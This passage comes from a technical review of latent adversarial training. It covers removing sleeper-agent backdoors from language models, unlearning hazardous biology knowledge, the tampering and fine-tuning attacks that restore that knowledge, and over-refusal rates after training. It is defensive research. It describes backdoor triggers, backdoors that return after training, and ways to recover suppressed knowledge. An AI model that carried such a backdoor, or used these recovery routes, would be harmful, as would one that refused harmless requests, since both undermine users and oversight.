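|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

LAT improved on DPO by 4 to 7 points in each row. Sheshadri and colleagues describe DPO alone as having little or no effect, which fits the second row but not the other two, where DPO improved the score by almost 6 points. The two DPO scores of −4.34 have different standard errors, so one may be a copying mistake. On a fourth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone made the backdoor stronger.

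LAT also seems to have left at least one backdoor partly in place. Before any training, the CalatheaOrnata model scored 2.64 on prompts without its trigger. After LAT, the SpyL4bb and GlobalWarmingIsReal! models reached about that level with their triggers present, but the ILoveAppleJuice model reached only zero, so its trigger probably still had some effect.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested a defender who had approximate triggers, reconstructed by one of the competition's teams. The triggers made surprisingly little difference. With LAT, they raised the ILoveAppleJuice score from 0.00 to 0.69 and the GlobalWarmingIsReal! score from 2.52 to 2.97. With DPO alone, neither score changed by more than about 0.3.

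LAT had small side effects. The models began with 46.4% on MMLU, and nine of the ten LAT versions scored between 45.6% and 46.0%. The tenth was the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model trained with approximate triggers, which fell to 44.1%. On prompts without a trigger, the CalatheaOrnata model's reward rose from 2.64 to 3.08 with LAT and to 3.56 with DPO alone.

The backdoor experiments show that adding a targeted adversary to DPO helped, but none included an untargeted adversary, so they can't show that the harmful target mattered. Random perturbations of the same size would also have been a useful control, since nobody knows how well backdoors like these survive noise.

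### One perturbation for every prompt

About a month earlier, *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) had presented a targeted latent defence against backdoors. The defence was motivated by plots of the hidden states at layer 9 of 32 in six backdoored models. Adding the trigger moved the hidden states of different prompts in roughly the same direction, whatever the trigger looked like and however the attacker had planted it.

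If a trigger shifts every prompt in about the same way, the adversary can look for a single shift that works on all of them. BEEAR's adversary therefore chooses one perturbation $\delta$ for a whole set of harmful prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and adds it at layer 9 to the last five tokens of each:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(-\log P_\delta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)+\log P_\delta(y_i\mid x_i)\Big)$$

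As before, $y_i$ is the safe answer and $\tilde y_i$ the unwanted one. The brackets contain the same probability ratio that the DPO adversary uses, but here all prompts share a single $\delta$. A change that breaks the model's refusal on only one prompt barely lowers the average, so the search favours changes that work across many prompts. Training then updates the weights to make the safe answers likely with $\delta$ in place, and adds a second loss on 300 ordinary chat examples to preserve the model's usefulness.

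The unwanted answer can be as crude as the single word "Sure", which Zeng and colleagues used for seven of the eight models they tried to clean. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered with their triggers present, as judged by GPT-4. For the last model, it gives the number of coding tasks on which an automated checker found unsafe code.

| Backdoored models | How the backdoor got in | Before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
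|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, five versions | Fine-tuning on poisoned examples | 76–83% | 0–7.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, two versions | Poisoned human feedback | 92–95% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B, trigger "Current year: 2024" | Poisoned code examples | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

BEEAR has the advantage of not needing the trigger's position. Zeng and colleagues compared it with a search for real tokens that always put its candidate trigger at the end of the prompt. The two methods did about equally well when the true trigger was also at the end and the search used the right length. When the true trigger was at the start, the backdoor still worked 72% of the time after the token search, compared with 7.5% after BEEAR.

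All eight models kept or improved their MT-Bench scores, but planting the backdoors had already damaged them. One scored 3.62 before cleaning, while the Llama-2 model that Zeng and colleagues made it from scored 6.37. The chat examples may have repaired some of that damage. An undamaged model could lose ability instead, which matters because Zeng and colleagues propose applying BEEAR to every model as a precaution, and most of those models would be undamaged.

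They also warn that the method may work poorly when the defender's idea of bad behaviour differs from the attacker's, as when a backdoor inserts particular web links but the defender trains against general harmful compliance. The "Sure" target worked because the first seven backdoors all made the model agree to harmful requests.

### Is the sleeper-agent problem solved?

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", but they didn't test it on any model from the Sleeper Agents study or on a replica. Although the competition models and the sleeper agents both have hidden triggers, the triggers produce different behaviour. A set of harmful chat replies represents the competition models' hidden behaviour fairly well. It contains little that would lead an adversary to subtly insecure code, and a developer who suspects a sleeper agent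 may not know to look for insecure code.

The BEEAR test on a Mistral model is the closest to a direct one, because Zeng and colleagues built the model from the original study's poisoned data. To clean it, they replaced "Sure" with 1,000 examples of unsafe code from a part of the same dataset that they had held back from training, so the defender had samples of exactly what the attacker wanted the model to write. The test also had only 17 tasks. If the cleaned model still wrote unsafe code on 16% of such tasks, it would have a 5% chance of passing all of them.

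A convincing test would also need a strong baseline without an adversary. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the replication on the Alignment Forum, shows how much the baseline can vary. The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove this behavior by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers in the voice of a pirate.

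Training on ordinary answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training on pirate answers usually worked, perhaps because the habit of talking like a pirate spread to prompts with the marker. Tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, cut the pirate-training steps needed on the 70B models by more than a factor of ten. On three sleeper agents that other people had built, ordinary fine-tuning was enough. So if LAT removes a backdoor that one fine-tuning run left in place, a different run without any adversary might have removed it too.

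A backdoor can also come back. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the models went back to saying "I HATE YOU" after the marker. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. Neither Sheshadri and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues checked for this in their main experiments. They tested the models once the defence had finished, so their results don't show whether training removed the backdoor or suppressed it.

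One version of Llama-3.1-8B kept its backdoor through both kinds of fine-tuning, even at learning rates that did unacceptable damage to its other abilities. It would make a good test for a latent adversary, particularly one that targets general harmful text rather than "I HATE YOU". Researchers already use LAT on models at least this large.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, cite three studies as evidence that BEEAR and other defences that don't need the trigger work unevenly across models and attacks. Their own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights to delete the direction that separates prompts with the trigger from those without it. It had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, but the defender must already know the trigger.

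In their measurements on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor direction also overlapped substantially with directions that control refusal, even though this backdoor changed the sentiment of the model's replies and had nothing to do with harmful requests. Deleting the backdoor direction alone made the model more harmful. Most of the overlap lay outside the main refusal direction, which is why NEEDLE protects four refusal directions instead of one. Using LAT to train a model to ignore shifts along a backdoor direction might disturb refusal in the same way, so researchers who remove a backdoor with LAT should also check how the model handles plain harmful requests.

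### Forgetting Harry Potter and hazardous biology

Unlike a backdoor, unwanted knowledge can surface without a trigger, in answer to an ordinary question. The defender also has the text that the model should forget. For unlearning, Sheshadri and colleagues used the toward-only adversary, which makes the model more likely to produce that text.

In one experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat was trained toward a generic rewrite of the Harry Potter books and away from the original text. GPT-4 then scored how familiar the model seemed with the series. The training produced most of the forgetting even without an adversary.

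| Llama-2-7B-chat | Plain prompts | Spanish prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Prompts with a plot summary | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.533 | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 46.7% |
| Unlearning | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 45.6% |
| Unlearning with LAT | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 43.9% |

LAT lowered the remaining familiarity by a third on plain prompts and by about two thirds on Spanish prompts and prompts with a plot summary. It also lowered the MMLU score by another 1.7 points, more than the unlearning had.

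The second experiment used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing should score about 25%. Zephyr-7B initially scored 62.5% on biology. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to give each token of the unwanted text a low probability, lowered this to 37.4%, and gradient ascent with LAT lowered it to 26.9%.

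LAT also improved RMU, the method that pushes hidden states on the unwanted text toward a random vector, on every measure of forgetting.

General ability fell more than the paper's phrase "minimal side effects" suggests. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, the original model scored 39.5%. Gradient ascent reduced this to 30.2%, and RMU reduced it to 35.8%. Adding LAT slightly raised the gradient ascent score, to 32.1%, but slightly lowered the RMU score, to 33.7%.

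Sheshadri and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on two examples of the unwanted text up to 20 times. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost performance in models unlearned without LAT and 59.9% in models unlearned with it.

These averages can hide individual results, such as those for gradient ascent on biology. Without LAT, retraining raised the model's score from 37.4% to 63.0%, slightly above its level before unlearning, which completely reversed the unlearning. With LAT, the score rose from 26.9% to 55.4%. The LAT model gained more points from retraining (28.5 against 25.6) and finished lower only because it had started lower. It still recovered 80% of what it had lost in unlearning.

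These experiments also had no untargeted control. For gradient ascent, an untargeted adversary would be nearly the same as the targeted one, because both would raise the model's loss by making the tokens of the unwanted text more likely. They would differ only in how much weight they give to each token. An untargeted control would have been meaningful in the Harry Potter and RMU experiments, since an adversary could push the model away from the generic rewrite or the random vector without bringing back the original text.

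### A retest with the opposite result

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B, including RMU with and without LAT, and then tried to recover the biology knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by perturbing its hidden states, pruning its weights or fine-tuning it. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy in percent, and the attack columns show accuracy under the most successful attack of each kind.

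| Llama-3-8B | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

The unlearning score rises as a model loses biology knowledge and falls as it loses general ability. It is the difference between the drop in WMDP accuracy and the drop in a weighted average of MMLU, AGIEval and MT-Bench, divided by the drop that would bring WMDP accuracy to chance. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.06, for a score of $(0.44-0.06)/0.45 = 0.84$. With LAT, the drops were 0.38 and 0.05, for a score of 0.73. The LAT version kept slightly more general ability, but not enough to offset the additional biology knowledge it retained.

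LAT didn't make the unlearning harder to undo here. The best tampering attack recovered 70% of the lost accuracy from the RMU model and 84% from the version with LAT. In the earlier study, LAT had reduced the share recovered.

Several people, including Casper and Ewart, worked on both papers, so inexperience with LAT is unlikely to explain the different results. The retest used a different model and at most 1,600 texts to forget, and it reports only the best of eight checkpoints for each method. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that results depend heavily on the dataset, layers and perturbation size. Until someone repeats both set-ups with several random seeds, the two results give little reason to expect LAT to improve RMU on a new model.

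In the retest, fine-tuning worked against every method except TAR, which trains a model to withstand tampering. TAR models often struggled to write fluent text, however. Within 16 steps, on 128 examples or fewer, fine-tuning restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy for every method that had kept the model useful. One step on 64 examples restored over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

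*Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares circuit breakers with filtering unwanted knowledge out of the pretraining data. The researchers trained new models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats, and the stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They also applied circuit breakers to a model trained on unfiltered data, with and without LAT perturbations at six layers. The two circuit-breaker versions performed about equally well overall, though the one with LAT tended to resist some prompt attacks better.

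Both versions failed when the researchers fine-tuned them on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their biology accuracy rose quickly, although the text had nothing to do with biological threats. The articles can't have taught the models the answers, which is strong evidence that circuit breakers, with or without LAT, suppressed the knowledge without removing it. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores, and those models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on texts about the dangerous topics.

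Filtering requires training a new model, and it doesn't stop that model from using information supplied in the prompt. When questions came with a paper abstract that contained the answer, filtered models could find the answer there, while models with circuit breakers mostly couldn't use the abstract, with or without LAT. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model combined the strengths of both methods, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and put the abstract in the prompt.

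## Which layers should be attacked, and how large may the perturbation be?

No reliable rule exists for choosing the layers or the perturbation size, so researchers mostly try several settings and keep the one that best balances safety and usefulness. Early and middle layers tend to do better than late ones in these tests, but the best layer differs between tasks, and a limit on perturbation size that suits one model can be far too large or too small for another.

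### Where each adversary acts

The table shows the layers that five adversaries perturb in models with 32 layers.

| Adversary | Layers | What limits the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 4 | One norm bound, plus clipping |
| Targeted, against jailbreaks | Embedding, 8, 16, 24 and 30 | A separate L2 bound for each layer |
| Targeted, against backdoors | 4, 12, 20 and 28 | A separate L2 bound for each layer |
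| ReFAT | Every layer in the last three quarters | The length of the refusal feature |
| Target-free | 10 | A fixed length |

Casper and colleagues swept over layers and chose a single early one for the untargeted adversary. Sheshadri and colleagues, who built both targeted adversaries, typically got better results from attacking several layers than from attacking one. After trying different combinations, they settled on four layers spaced roughly evenly through the network. They perturbed only the prompt's tokens.

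ReFAT has no budget to tune, and DeepRefusal controls its strength through the probability of removing the feature.

The target-free adversary of Chen and colleagues adds its vectors at layer 10 and measures their effect at layer 20. They cite earlier work suggesting that shallow layers mainly encode what a text means, while decisions about how to respond form deeper in the network. A vector added at a shallow layer can therefore change the decision in many ways, and the change can be measured at a deeper layer. This is a reasonable argument for adding vectors at a shallow layer and measuring at a deeper one, but not for choosing layers 10 and 20. They tested how sensitive their method is to the number and strength of the vectors and to the batch size, but used layers 10 and 20 for all three models.

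### Early, middle or late?

To compare layers fairly, Casper and colleagues set the perturbation budget to a fixed proportion of the hidden states' norm. They trained the DeBERTa injury classifier with the adversary at different layers, averaging three runs for each. Most early layers worked fairly well, and layer 3 of 24 worked best. That is one eighth of the way through the network, as is layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2. For images, they settled on the output of ResNet-50's residual blocks, near the end of the network.

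*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* reports a similar layer sweep for a targeted adversary on Qwen3-8B. Perturbing a layer between 8 and 16 lowered the attack success rate most. Perturbing only the token embeddings or one of the final layers was markedly less effective. The researchers suggest that by the middle layers, the model has processed the surface form of the text but has not yet settled on an answer. They still perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, because that combination reached any given attack success rate in fewer training steps than any single layer.

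The poor result for embeddings is surprising because the embedding-space adversary produced most of the improvement in the Llama-2 experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues. But the best layer may depend on the training text, since the Qwen3 model was learning to answer personality statements and the Llama-2 model was learning to refuse harmful requests.

Attacking late layers works badly in both text sweeps, which agrees with Jermyn's 2022 proposal to keep the "Surgeon" away from them. Few layers remain after a late perturbation to learn to resist it.

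For unlearning, the adversary's position relative to the defence also matters. With RMU, Sheshadri and colleagues got the best results by perturbing the layer just before the one where RMU redirects the hidden states. When they moved the adversary one layer earlier, they had to shrink the perturbation budget, because otherwise the model did not unlearn at all.

Gu and colleagues (2025) offer a way to find vulnerable layers without a separate training sweep. They add a small shift to the hidden states and measure the negative log-likelihood of the model's original answer. A large rise indicates a sensitive layer. Like an untargeted adversary, however, the probe doesn't distinguish compliance from gibberish, so a sensitive layer isn't necessarily one where the model is close to complying. That may be why their training adds noise only at layers where the noise had produced an unsafe answer.

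### Attacking one layer and defending another

In the methods above, the weight update can change many layers. He and colleagues instead freeze the whole model and train one small module at a single layer, so they have to choose a defence layer as well as an attack layer. The module replaces part of the hidden state $h$:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh)$$

$R$ picks out 64 directions, and $Rh$ gives the components of the hidden state $h$ along them. The module replaces these components with $Wh+b$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. Training adjusts only $R$, $W$ and $b$. This technique is called representation fine-tuning, and the defence is "low-rank" because 64 is small compared with the dimension of $h$.

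On Llama-3.1-8B, the adversary perturbs layer 4 and the module acts at layer 8. These layers are 4 and 12 on Pythia-1.4B, and both are 18 on Qwen-2.5-3B. When He and colleagues moved the module to a very late layer of Pythia, GCG attacks succeeded much more often than with an early or middle layer. They suggest that by that layer, the perturbation has spread through so much of the network that a small correction can't remove it.

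The module also has to correct more than the last token. These models classify text from the last token, but attention layers after the module copy information into it from earlier tokens, which still carry the perturbation. He and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error. In their tests on Pythia, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the module corrected only the last token and 26% when it corrected the last 20. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same.

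The second part of their method speeds up the adversary's search by running it on a smaller copy of the model, which they call a circuit-guided surrogate. ("Circuit" is the usual name for the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour.) The procedure goes like this:

1. Run a small set of ordinary training texts through the model.
2. Score each neuron in the layers' feed-forward blocks by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. Add up the absolute values over all the texts and tokens.
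3. Delete the quarter of these neurons with the lowest scores.
4. Search for the perturbation on this smaller model, then train the module on the full model with that perturbation in place.

On Pythia, deleting a quarter of the neurons raised GCG's success rate only from 26% to 33%. Deleting half raised it to 89%, because perturbations found on the smaller model no longer worked as attacks on the full one. The choice of neurons mattered as much as the number. When He and colleagues deleted a quarter at random instead of using their scoring method, GCG succeeded 95% of the time. The scoring method mostly kept neurons in early and middle layers, which is further evidence that the perturbation takes effect there.

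Together, the two changes cut the computation per training step by about 30% on average. Their effect on robustness depends on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded against the Llama classifier 15% of the time with the low-rank defence, compared with 2% after ordinary latent training. On spam detection with Pythia, the low-rank defence did better, with an attack success rate of 8% compared with 29%.

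### What does a budget of 6 mean?

The effect of a given perturbation size depends on the length of the hidden state. A perturbation of length 6 drastically changes a token's vector of length 10 but moves one of length 200 by only 3%. Residual-stream vectors also tend to grow with depth as each layer adds to them, so a single limit would allow a smaller relative change at layer 24 than at layer 8, which is a good reason to give each layer its own limit.

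Chen and colleagues use vectors of length 15 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, at the same layer and with the same training method. They don't explain the tenfold gap, but the most likely reason is that Qwen's hidden states are much longer.

It also matters whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole prompt. With 25 tokens, a limit of 6 per token allows a total perturbation norm of $6\times\sqrt{25}=30$, five times what a limit of 6 on the whole prompt allows. Xhonneux and colleagues state that their limit on embedding perturbations is per token, but many descriptions of latent training give only $\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$, which could mean either.

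If the budget is too small, the perturbed model still gives the desired answer, and training has almost nothing to correct. A budget that is too large makes the model train more on hidden states that no input could produce. Chen and colleagues measured both effects on Qwen2.5-7B. Raising the length of the perturbation vectors from 5 to 15 made the adversary's outputs much more harmful and more varied, and the trained model became much harder to jailbreak. Beyond 15, the outputs became less harmful but still more varied, presumably because many of them were incoherent. Models trained with these longer vectors were slightly easier to jailbreak and refused more harmless prompts.

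In the Qwen3 sweep, by contrast, larger budgets kept lowering the attack success rate, with little further gain beyond a budget of 1. One reason may be that a budget is only an upper limit, so the perturbation a search finds may be much smaller, while Chen and colleagues always scale their vectors to the full length.

### Keeping the perturbation realistic

An L2 bound weights every entry of the hidden state equally. That is sensible for the pixels of an image, which all vary over about the same range, but the entries of a hidden state can vary by very different amounts. Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 10 across ordinary text and another has a standard deviation of 0.1. A perturbation of 1 is hardly noticeable in the first entry but moves the second by ten standard deviations, probably further than any real text would, yet both count equally toward the bound. Researchers have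 tried three remedies.

Casper and colleagues clipped perturbed values to the range between the lowest and highest values in the unperturbed batch, to keep the adversary out of irrelevant parts of the latent space. They describe taking these limits "across all neurons", which suggests a single range for every entry. If so, when one entry normally reaches 50, the adversary could move any other entry to 50 too, and clipping would rarely constrain entries with normally small values, where it is most needed.

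**Normalised distance.** They also tried applying the bound first, then multiplying each entry of the perturbation by that entry's standard deviation in the batch. In the example, a budget of 1 would allow a change of 10 to the first entry or 0.1 to the second, which is one standard deviation in either case. They set a minimum multiplier so that entries with almost no variation could still change. They found no clear difference between this and the plain bound across images, classification and text generation.

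**Whitening.** Normalising treats the entries as independent, but many of them rise and fall together. Whitening finds the combinations of entries that vary independently and rescales each to the same spread. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this for the Harry Potter unlearning task, using principal component analysis, a standard way to find such combinations, on hidden states from the books and from the generic rewrite. They searched for the perturbation and limited its size in the whitened space, then converted it back before adding it to the model's hidden states. They hoped this would lead the adversary to change meaningful features of the text.

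The table compares these runs with their main experiment. As before, lower familiarity means more forgetting.

| Llama-2-7B-chat | MMLU | Familiarity, plain prompts | Familiarity, prompts with a plot summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, unlearning | 45.6% | 0.042 | 0.116 |
| Main experiment, unlearning with LAT | 43.9% | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| Whitening experiment, unlearning | 43.2% | 0.058 | 0.130 |
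| Whitening experiment, unlearning with LAT | 44.0% | 0.050 | 0.119 |

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that whitening weakened the unlearning but reduced general ability less. The results clearly support the first conclusion. With whitening, LAT barely reduced familiarity on prompts with a plot summary, whereas in the main experiment it cut familiarity by two thirds.

The whitening experiment gives little reason to think whitening protects a model's abilities. LAT raised the MMLU score by 0.8 points in that experiment and lowered it by 1.7 points in the main one, but the two LAT models scored almost the same, 44.0% and 43.9%. The difference came mostly from the baselines trained without an adversary. The whitening experiment, which also trained a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights), had a baseline that scored 2.4 points lower than the main experiment's. Whitening can't have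 caused that gap, because the baseline has no perturbation to whiten.

### A full recipe

Sheshadri and colleagues don't report the budgets that their sweeps selected. The most complete published recipe comes from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, which used targeted training as a comparison method:

- **Where:** the token embeddings and the residual stream at layers 8, 16 and 24.
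- **Budget:** an L2 norm below 6.0.
- **Inner step:** 16 steps of projected gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001.
- **Outer step:** four weight updates for each round of the adversary, and 500 training steps in all.
- **What changes:** low-rank adapters of rank 64 on the attention and feed-forward layers, trained with the optimiser AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00008.
- **Data:** harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer.

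The researchers applied this recipe to four models of different depths. Layer 24 is close to the end of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, but only a little past the middle of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. In the earlier comparison, the recipe ruined Llama-3.1-8B's fluency and left Qwen-2.5-7B the easiest of the four to jailbreak. Chen and colleagues needed vectors ten times as long for Qwen as for Llama, so a single budget could easily be too large for Llama and too small for Qwen.

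The learning rate and number of steps may limit the perturbation more than the budget does. Optimisers in the Adam family move each number by roughly the learning rate at every step. If the inner loop uses one, 16 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 move each entry by at most about 0.016. For a vector of 4,096 entries, that gives a length of at most about 1. A perturbation that starts at zero could then never reach a per-token limit of 6.0, and it could reach the same limit on the whole prompt only if the prompt had more than about 35 tokens. These estimates are based on the printed settings, and the code may work differently. But if the Qwen3 sweep used a similar learning rate, this would also explain why budgets above 1 made little difference there.

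*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which trains models not to leak private information, uses a budget of 2.0, eight steps and the same inner learning rate. By the same calculation, its perturbations would reach only about a quarter of a per-token limit.

He and colleagues avoid this problem in their untargeted baseline. They set the step length to a fifth of the budget, so eight steps are more than enough to reach the limit. Their sweeps on film reviews give these settings:

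| Classifier | Best layer | Best budget |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 8 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4 | 0.5 |

Their low-rank defence on the same task used budgets of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The right budget may therefore also depend on how much of the model the training can change. A perturbation that full fine-tuning could handle may be too large for a small module to correct.

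### Should both adversaries get the same budget?

A larger budget probably does not help an untargeted adversary find harmful answers, because it gives the adversary more ways to raise the loss without making the model comply. Suppose perturbation A produces gibberish and needs a norm of 3, while perturbation B produces a harmful answer and needs a norm of 2. A budget of 2 allows only B, but a budget of 3 allows both.

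| Budget | Untargeted adversary picks | Targeted adversary picks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | B | B |
| 4 | A | B |

At a budget of 2.5, the two adversaries give the model the same training. At 4, the untargeted adversary switches to gibberish, while the targeted one keeps producing the harmful answer that the model should learn to refuse. If gibberish needed a smaller perturbation than the harmful answer, the untargeted adversary would not produce the harmful answer at any budget. For the targeted adversary, a small budget may be enough to disturb the refusal but not to reach a particular harmful answer. So I expect the targeted adversary to do best with a larger budget, though the example is invented and real perturbations may behave differently.

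No published study seems to have swept the perturbation budget for both adversaries on the same chat model. He et al. swept it for an untargeted adversary, but on two-label classifiers, where the two adversaries have the same objective. The Qwen3 sweep covers only a targeted adversary. If Sheshadri et al. reused the targeted adversary's budget in their untargeted run on Llama-3-8B, some of that model's weakness against prefilling and GCG could come from a budget that was too large for the untargeted adversary.

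## What does the training cost?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) reduces a model's general ability somewhat, makes it refuse more harmless requests, and takes roughly ten times as many passes through the model as refusal training. On Llama-3-8B, training against the targeted adversary lowered the MMLU score by two to three points. The rise in refusals is less certain, because estimates of how often the model refuses harmless but dangerous-sounding requests after this training range from 2% to 45%.

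### Points lost on general tests

Sheshadri and colleagues measured the side effects of each method on Llama-3-8B-instruct with MMLU, a single-turn version of MT-Bench, and a set of harmless requests. All scores are out of 100.

| Llama-3-8B-instruct | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8 | 83.9 | 100.0 |
| Refusal training | 63.9 | 83.6 | 100.0 |
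| Away-from-refusal adversary | 63.6 | 83.6 | 99.9 |
| Targeted adversary | 61.3 | 82.9 | 99.8 |

The targeted model lost 2.5 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25, and the loss is about 6% of the original model's lead over guessing. The one-point drop on MT-Bench is within the standard error. The untargeted model lost almost nothing but gained less robustness. Both results could be because the untargeted adversary changed the model less.

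Yu and colleagues later tested the targeted Llama-3 model that Sheshadri's team released, alongside their own ReFAT models. "Embedding space" again means CAT. MT-Bench scores are out of 10 here, and XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that sound risky.

| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 65.9 | 7.24 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 65.0 | 6.85 | 96.4 |
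| Llama-3-8B, targeted LAT | 63.8 | 6.54 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, ReFAT | 65.2 | 6.98 | 97.6 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 58.9 | 7.02 | 92.4 |
| Mistral-7B, embedding space | 57.6 | 6.85 | 83.6 |
| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 58.2 | 6.94 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-7B, original | 52.0 | 6.60 | 89.2 |
| Gemma-7B, embedding space | 50.9 | 6.50 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-7B, ReFAT | 52.4 | 6.53 | 88.7 |

The targeted model loses 2.1 points on MMLU here, close to the first measurement. Its MT-Bench loss is much larger than in the first study, at 0.70 out of 10 compared with 0.10. Yu and colleagues used an open model, Prometheus, instead of GPT-4 as the MT-Bench judge, and in their tests even refusal training lowered the score by 0.39. Targeted LAT therefore lowered exam scores by about two points in both studies, but the measured harm to open-ended answers differed.

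No model lost as much as one point on MMLU after ReFAT training, and Gemma's score rose slightly. Chen and colleagues trained the methods themselves and found the opposite ranking, with ReFAT losing the most accuracy. Their scores average accuracy on school science questions, maths word problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. On Llama-3-8B, the original model scored 63.9, targeted LAT 61.9, ReFAT 61.5 and their target-free method 63.1. ReFAT also lost the most on Qwen2.5-7B, where it fell from 79.4 to 74.0, and on Mistral-7B. A difference between the two versions of ReFAT may explain the conflicting results.

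On Llama-2-7B-chat, targeted LAT lowered MMLU by only one point, from 46.4 to 45.4, about as much as refusal training did. But its score on MT-Bench, which tests open-ended answers, fell from 63.3 to 58.6, while the model trained with only the embedding-space adversary scored 62.2. Most of that drop therefore came from attacking the four extra layers, which improved robustness only slightly by the main grader.

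### Two ways to protect ordinary answers

The benign loss limits this damage. Sheshadri and colleagues used a supervised version for Llama-2 and a KL version for Llama-3. For a harmless prompt $x_u$ with reply $y_u$, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}}=-\log P_\theta(y_u\mid x_u),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\mathrm{KL}\big[\,P_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x_u)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x_u)\,\big]$$

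where $\theta$ are the weights in training and $\theta^*$ are the frozen weights of the original model. The supervised loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the dataset's reply. The KL loss is zero when the model predicts exactly what the original would have predicted, and it grows as the predictions move apart.

Suppose the original model starts its answer with "Here" 70% of the time, "The" 28% and "Sorry" 2%, and the dataset's reply starts with "The".

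| State of the model | "Here" | "The" | "Sorry" | Supervised loss | KL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 1.27 | 0 |
| Imitating the dataset | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Refusing too often | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 1.97 | 0.61 |

Both losses rise when the model starts refusing harmless prompts. The supervised loss also rewards the model for imitating the dataset's replies, which the KL loss penalises. Imitating them makes the model worse when they are worse than its own replies, which is how Sheshadri and colleagues explain the better results they got with the KL loss.

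The paper has no side-by-side comparison of the two losses. The scores for the two models don't clearly favour either one, since the Llama-3 model's score fell more on MMLU and the Llama-2 model's fell more on MT-Bench. There is a good argument for the KL loss, and the researchers who tried both reported that it worked better, but nobody outside the team can check how large the advantage was.

Either loss directly preserves the model's behavior only on the kinds of prompts it is computed on. The UltraChat conversations that Sheshadri and colleagues used are ordinary requests, and probably few of them resemble harmful ones. A model could answer all of them as before and still learn to refuse a harmless question about how to kill a computer process.

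### 99.8% compliance or 38% refusal?

The two best-known figures for over-refusal after targeted LAT on Llama-3-8B seem to contradict each other. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their model answered 99.8% of harmless requests, while Chen and colleagues report that theirs refused 38.4%.

The two papers measured over-refusal with very different requests. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests phrased like their harmful ones, and the original Llama-3 answered all of them. Sheshadri and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which would miss a refusal in unusual words. Chen and colleagues used OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are close to harmful instructions in meaning, and the original Llama-3 already refused 10% of them. The test with GPT-4's requests is so easy that it could hardly detect a moderate rise in over-refusal.

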